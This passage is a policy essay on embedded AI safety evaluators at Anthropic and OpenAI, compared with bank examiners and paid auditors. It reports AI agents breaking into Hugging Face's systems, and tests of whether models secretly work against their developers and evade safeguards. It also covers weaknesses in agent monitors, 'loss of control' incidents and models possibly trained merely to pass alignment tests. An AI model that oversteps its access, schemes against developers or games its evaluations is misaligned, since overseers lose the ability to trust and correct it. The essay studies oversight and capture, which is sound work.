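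That colleague's worry resembles Reiss's argument that firms tell a friendly regulator more. But an examiner with a legal right to the bank's records has less need to be friendly. The extracts come from one employee in a dispute with her employer, and journalists selected them, so we can't tell from them how common such meetings were. They are still better evidence of cultural capture than most, because they record what officials said at the time.

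In 2010, before the recordings, the Federal Reserve Board set up a committee to coordinate supervision of the largest banks. This moved authority from New York to Washington. After the recordings, the Board ordered reviews of whether dissenting views reached the people who made decisions. The OCC said in 2014 that it would make rotation more formal and rely more on lead experts, who compare large banks with one another. Both agencies generally limit a senior examiner to about five years at one bank.

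Rotating examiners interrupts their friendships with bank staff, but the regulator loses some of what they have learned about the bank. Comparing banks works better for an examiner who has come to see one bank's practices as normal. Neither helps if the examiner's superiors are the ones who defer to the bank. Rotation would not have helped in Segarra's case, for example, because she had been at Goldman for only a few months.

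### METR's team at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

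METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The first long test of the redaction rules came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible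 interpretations.

A reader can therefore see what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team inside Anthropic is walled off from its METR colleagues, so they may not be able to check it either. The article also notes that Anthropic admits the parallel with banks is imperfect.

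In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. A single agency had more than ten times as many examiners at JPMorgan, and they still missed the London trades, although the bank has far more offices and lines of business than Anthropic.

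### OpenAI's four assessors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

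- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

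Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to inspection, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The others are more independent, but within limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot most fully. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

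The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. The public could learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but hear nothing about the model that most worried the assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If employees OpenAI has not approved in advance contact the assessors, Apollo must involve the company before any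 substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. A bank examiner who heard something similar could demand the logs the same day. Apollo could ask for them, but OpenAI would decide whether to hand them over. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

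Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the same outlet that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but notes that no pilot checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He also quotes safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell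 an assessor.

| | Resident examiners at large US banks | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | The regulator, largely from compulsory fees on banks | Donors fund METR; Anthropic provides equipment and office space | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
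| Who can edit the reports? | Only the regulator, but the reports stay secret | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out |
| Do they rotate? | Senior examiners usually move within about five years | No known rule | Pilots are short, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Must anyone act on the findings? | The bank must respond, and the regulator can issue orders | No legal duty | No legal duty |

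Since 1991, American law has required regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. No equivalent rule requires an AI company or a government to act when an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous.

Bank examiners who move from one bank to another can make useful comparisons, but this rotation would be hard to copy at AI companies. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion in October would have stopped people working inside one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with and may come to see its practices as normal.

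### Can an evaluator stay independent of the company that invited it?

An evaluator chosen by a company can lose its place by being too critical, and if the company also pays it, it can lose income as well. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in announcing the deal, acknowledged that funding from a shared pool or from government would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is therefore also Anthropic's business partner, and would lose the project if the two fell out.

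Letting a company choose its evaluators can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. If ten evaluators study the same model and put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, their average is 5.5%. If the company knows their views and invites only the three most optimistic, the public sees an average of 2%.

The best evidence on paid inspectors comes from factory pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.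 The auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

A second team can check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again, but it has no such way to check a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developers. AI evaluators therefore have more room for honest error and for leniency that nobody can detect. That makes the Gujarat result more worrying for AI and its remedy harder to apply.

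METR is the strongest counterexample to the idea that inside access leads to capture. Reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's use of an internal survey, citing problems that included the sample size and the wording of the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. METR also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and it published notices of its work at both companies. Donations fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's favour would not bankrupt it. An evaluator also depends on its reputation, since approval from a group known for approving everything would reassure nobody.

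Concern for its reputation did not stop the audit firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. METR's independence also has weaknesses unrelated to money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that the rules on auditors' independence would probably disqualify METR from dealing with Anthropic at all.

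Cultural capture could develop under these conditions. But the rules for auditors depend on having plenty of qualified people with no ties to the company, and most people who can evaluate a frontier model know someone who builds one. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest. Disclosure helps readers discount a favourable report, but, as with the SEC's connected examiners, readers still can't see which questions the evaluators failed to ask.

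Gyges' other objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away, is harder to answer. Only a law could solve that problem; donations and good conduct by METR don't.

### Proposals to make evaluation compulsory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the company's pledge in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require all frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Companies could no longer send evaluators away at will, and the evaluators' findings could have consequences.

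David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Stigler's theory partly supports that charge, because large companies can afford compliance better than new rivals, and Anthropic would help to shape rules that suit its existing practices. But the proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, an unusual request from an industry that expects to control its regulator. Whether the law amounted to capture would depend on who chose the evaluators and whether small developers had to follow the same rules.

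In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose instead that governments decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods and could pay salaries that governments can't. Governments would monitor the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that failed.

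Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also means that people harmed by such misuse could not sue the developer, so a lax certifier would do more damage than a lax evaluator does now.

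Both schemes could solve the EU AI Office's staffing problem, because private bodies aren't bound by civil service pay. But companies choose among competing regulators and have reason to prefer a lenient one. In 2007, for example, Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that many regarded as more lenient. Between 2003 and 2008, one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of that agency's revenue, according to a Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency.

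Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to stop such a race by measuring outcomes. This could work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because a regulator with poor results would soon stand out, but it can't work in the same way for a rare catastrophe. If a serious accident has a 1% chance each year under a good regulator and a 5% chance under a bad one, the bad one would have a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

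### Why the state needs experts of its own

For rare dangers, the government can't wait for results, so it has to judge the quality of the evaluator's work. An inspector can check a financial auditor's work against detailed standards, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An official without technical knowledge would have to accept or reject the evaluator's judgement without being able to tell whether it was right.

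Germany's system had this weakness when Wirecard collapsed. BaFin could take over from FREP only if it doubted the panel's work, and a regulator can't form such doubts unless someone on its own staff follows the case closely.

The state can't easily rely on the evaluators for this judgement, because there are so few of them. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If the office asked METR whether an assessment of Anthropic was sound, it might be asking the people who wrote it. Testers at AISI or CAISI could give a second opinion, but only if they can see the evidence.

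A law could give them that access. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to officials who are bound to secrecy, as bank examiners are. A handful of specialists with legal access to the unredacted evidence could check whether it supports METR's conclusion and repeat the most important tests. This would take far fewer people than evaluating every model from the start, but they would still need enough skill to notice a faulty test.

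Courts will also need expert help. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers will presumably argue that some of the incidents did not amount to that. AISI found that a mistake in its own instructions had contributed to some of its agents' misbehaviour. A prosecutor who can't distinguish such a case from a real loss of control risks bringing the wrong cases to trial.
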